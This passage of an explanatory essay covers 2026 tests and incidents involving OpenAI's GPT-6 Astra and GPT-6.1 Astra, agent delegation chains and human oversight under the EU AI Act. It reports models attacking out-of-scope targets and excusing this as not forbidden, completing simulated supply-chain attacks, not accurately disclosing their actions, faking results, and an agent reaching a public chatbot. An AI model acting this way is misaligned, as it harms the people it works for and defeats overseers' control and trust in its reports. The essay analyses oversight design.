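AISI later tested a more explicit instruction in a simulation, telling GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, that anything not listed was outside its authorised environment. The model still sometimes attacked other simulated targets, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some cases the model acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden, a problem that clearer instructions can't solve on their own.

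AISI's headline finding from a test published on 28 September was that GPT-6 Astra completed simulated software supply chain attacks, which plant malicious code in programs that others rely on, far more often than its predecessor. But OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra stays within its limits better.

| Measure | Who tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
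| Cases of going beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | – | About half as many as Sol |

The second row comes from *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket complains that OpenAI left the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI did describe them in a longer document.

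Both sets of results could be right. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score higher even if it attempted no more of them. A model could also learn to respect the kinds of boundary its developer tests and still cross others. Both organisations acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. It is safest to treat a good result on one test of scope as weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

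GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, did worse on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had intended to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. The published accounts don't give the frequency of either behaviour.

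The new model was also less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persist through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Some obstacles are accidental, such as a missing file, and others are deliberate, such as a password. An agent that gets past both kinds finishes more work, so a firm that measures only finished tasks would prefer it.

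### How often does this happen in ordinary work?

Most of the tests above put agents in unusual situations, where the task was hacking and the filters were off. OpenAI's evidence on ordinary work is more encouraging. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in realistic office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data. The coding tasks in the table were also closer to everyday use, because OpenAI based that simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex.

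But half as many flags could mean a drop from one task in five to one in ten, or from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. A data scientist with fifty agents, each doing 20 tasks a day, would have to deal with 100 violations a day in the first case and one every ten days in the second. None of these sources gives a rate for ordinary use, and neither do the flags from Anthropic's internal monitoring, because a flag isn't proof of a violation. For now, a firm has to measure for itself how much supervision its agents need.

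### When agents delegate to agents

An agent may pass much of its work to other agents, which have less information about what the person wanted. Suppose the data scientist tells an agent to study 200 lost customers without contacting them. That agent asks a second agent to find out why these 200 people left, and the second asks a third to collect their reasons. The third agent then emails them. Both agents' requests were fair summaries of the ones they had received, but neither included the instruction not to contact the customers.

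If each hand-off preserved a restriction 95 per cent of the time, the restriction would survive five hand-offs 77 per cent of the time and ten hand-offs 60 per cent. The chance of two restrictions both surviving would be lower.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that each agent should pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. If the third agent has no access to email, it can't contact the customers, even if no one told it not to. Limits on permissions don't weaken as they pass from agent to agent, the way instructions do, although OpenAI's agents showed that technical barriers can fail too.

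Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. In the same paper's scheme, the first agent is responsible to the person for all the work it delegated, and then seeks compensation from the second. Each agent checks the next one's work and signs a report on it, so nobody has to inspect the whole chain. This depends on honest reports, because if one agent fakes its results, as some did in the ExploitGym runs, the agents above it may sign reports on work that was never done.

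For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. Software has no money of its own, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability and charge for it. If a task has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the charge would have to be at least $50. For cheap tasks, asking would probably make more sense.

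The firebreaks and signed reports are proposals. Limiting a program's permissions to what it needs is long-standing practice in computer security, but that doesn't show how well it would work when agents divide up the tasks and grant the permissions themselves. Written prohibitions have better evidence because Köbis and colleagues tested them in experiments, but those experiments didn't include a chain of agents in which a prohibition could get lost.

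### Why firms keep a person answerable

A firm that may have to pay for its agents' mistakes has a reason to keep somebody in charge of the agents and looking for mistakes. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, the company that sold a program that the department said helped landlords fix rents.

In the example of the $50,000 loss, a perfect check would be worth $50 per task, so a check that costs $30 pays for itself only if it catches more than 60 per cent of the failures. If the person catches fewer, the firm would save money by dropping the check and paying for the damage. Liability alone may therefore not be enough to keep a person involved when harm is rare or checks miss many failures.

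Firms also need to be able to explain failures. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. METR's investigation shows how hard such a record can be to use. It covered about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

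Whoever controls an audit can also limit what it finds. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents and look for their causes in training. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive and suggested that the law should require investigations after serious incidents.

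The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for hiring people and for monitoring and evaluating workers. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under Article 26, firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

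These duties have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The retailer's study of lost customers would probably not count as high-risk, but software that rated its warehouse staff would.

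### Can an overseer be blamed without being in control?

A firm could meet such demands on paper by naming an overseer who has little real ability to oversee anything. Tomašev and colleagues warn against this. They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has no meaningful control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Someone who has to approve 500 actions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so she has real authority over very few of them.

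The overseer may also get the blame for someone else's choice. Suppose a manager tells an agent to maximise profit, the agent misleads customers, and the overseer approves its message along with 499 others. Her name is on the approval, and the manager can claim to have asked only for profit. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal also makes it easier for the manager to request dishonest work without feeling responsible.

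The incidents of 2026 show that the right to stop a machine is not enough to control it. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. AISI stopped its own test within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

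The software maintainer who refused the malicious code had much better control, although AISI had not appointed anyone there to oversee its agent. The project could not accept the code without human approval, so waiting did no harm. The reviewer could also examine the code itself instead of the agent's account of it. AISI still considers several cases close calls, because they depended on somebody being alert.

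The objection is right about overseers who are overloaded or learn of problems too late, but human oversight doesn't have to work that way. Article 14 helps to some extent because it requires a system that people can understand and stop, so a signature alone would not satisfy it. But it can't guarantee that the overseer will notice the one bad action in 500.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine actions through without interruption and deliberately making approval harder when a case is uncertain, for example by asking the overseer to write down her reasons. If the system interrupts her too often, she will start to approve everything out of habit. The firm would also have to give her time for the difficult cases. If she handled 500 actions a day and one in ten required a reason that took five minutes to write, she would spend more than four hours a day on writing alone.

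A firm's incentive to appoint a scapegoat depends on who pays for mistakes. If an employee's approval protects the firm or its managers from liability, the firm gains from having her sign even when she can't check anything. If the firm has to pay either way, it benefits from her approval only when she catches mistakes, so it has a reason to give her fewer actions to approve.
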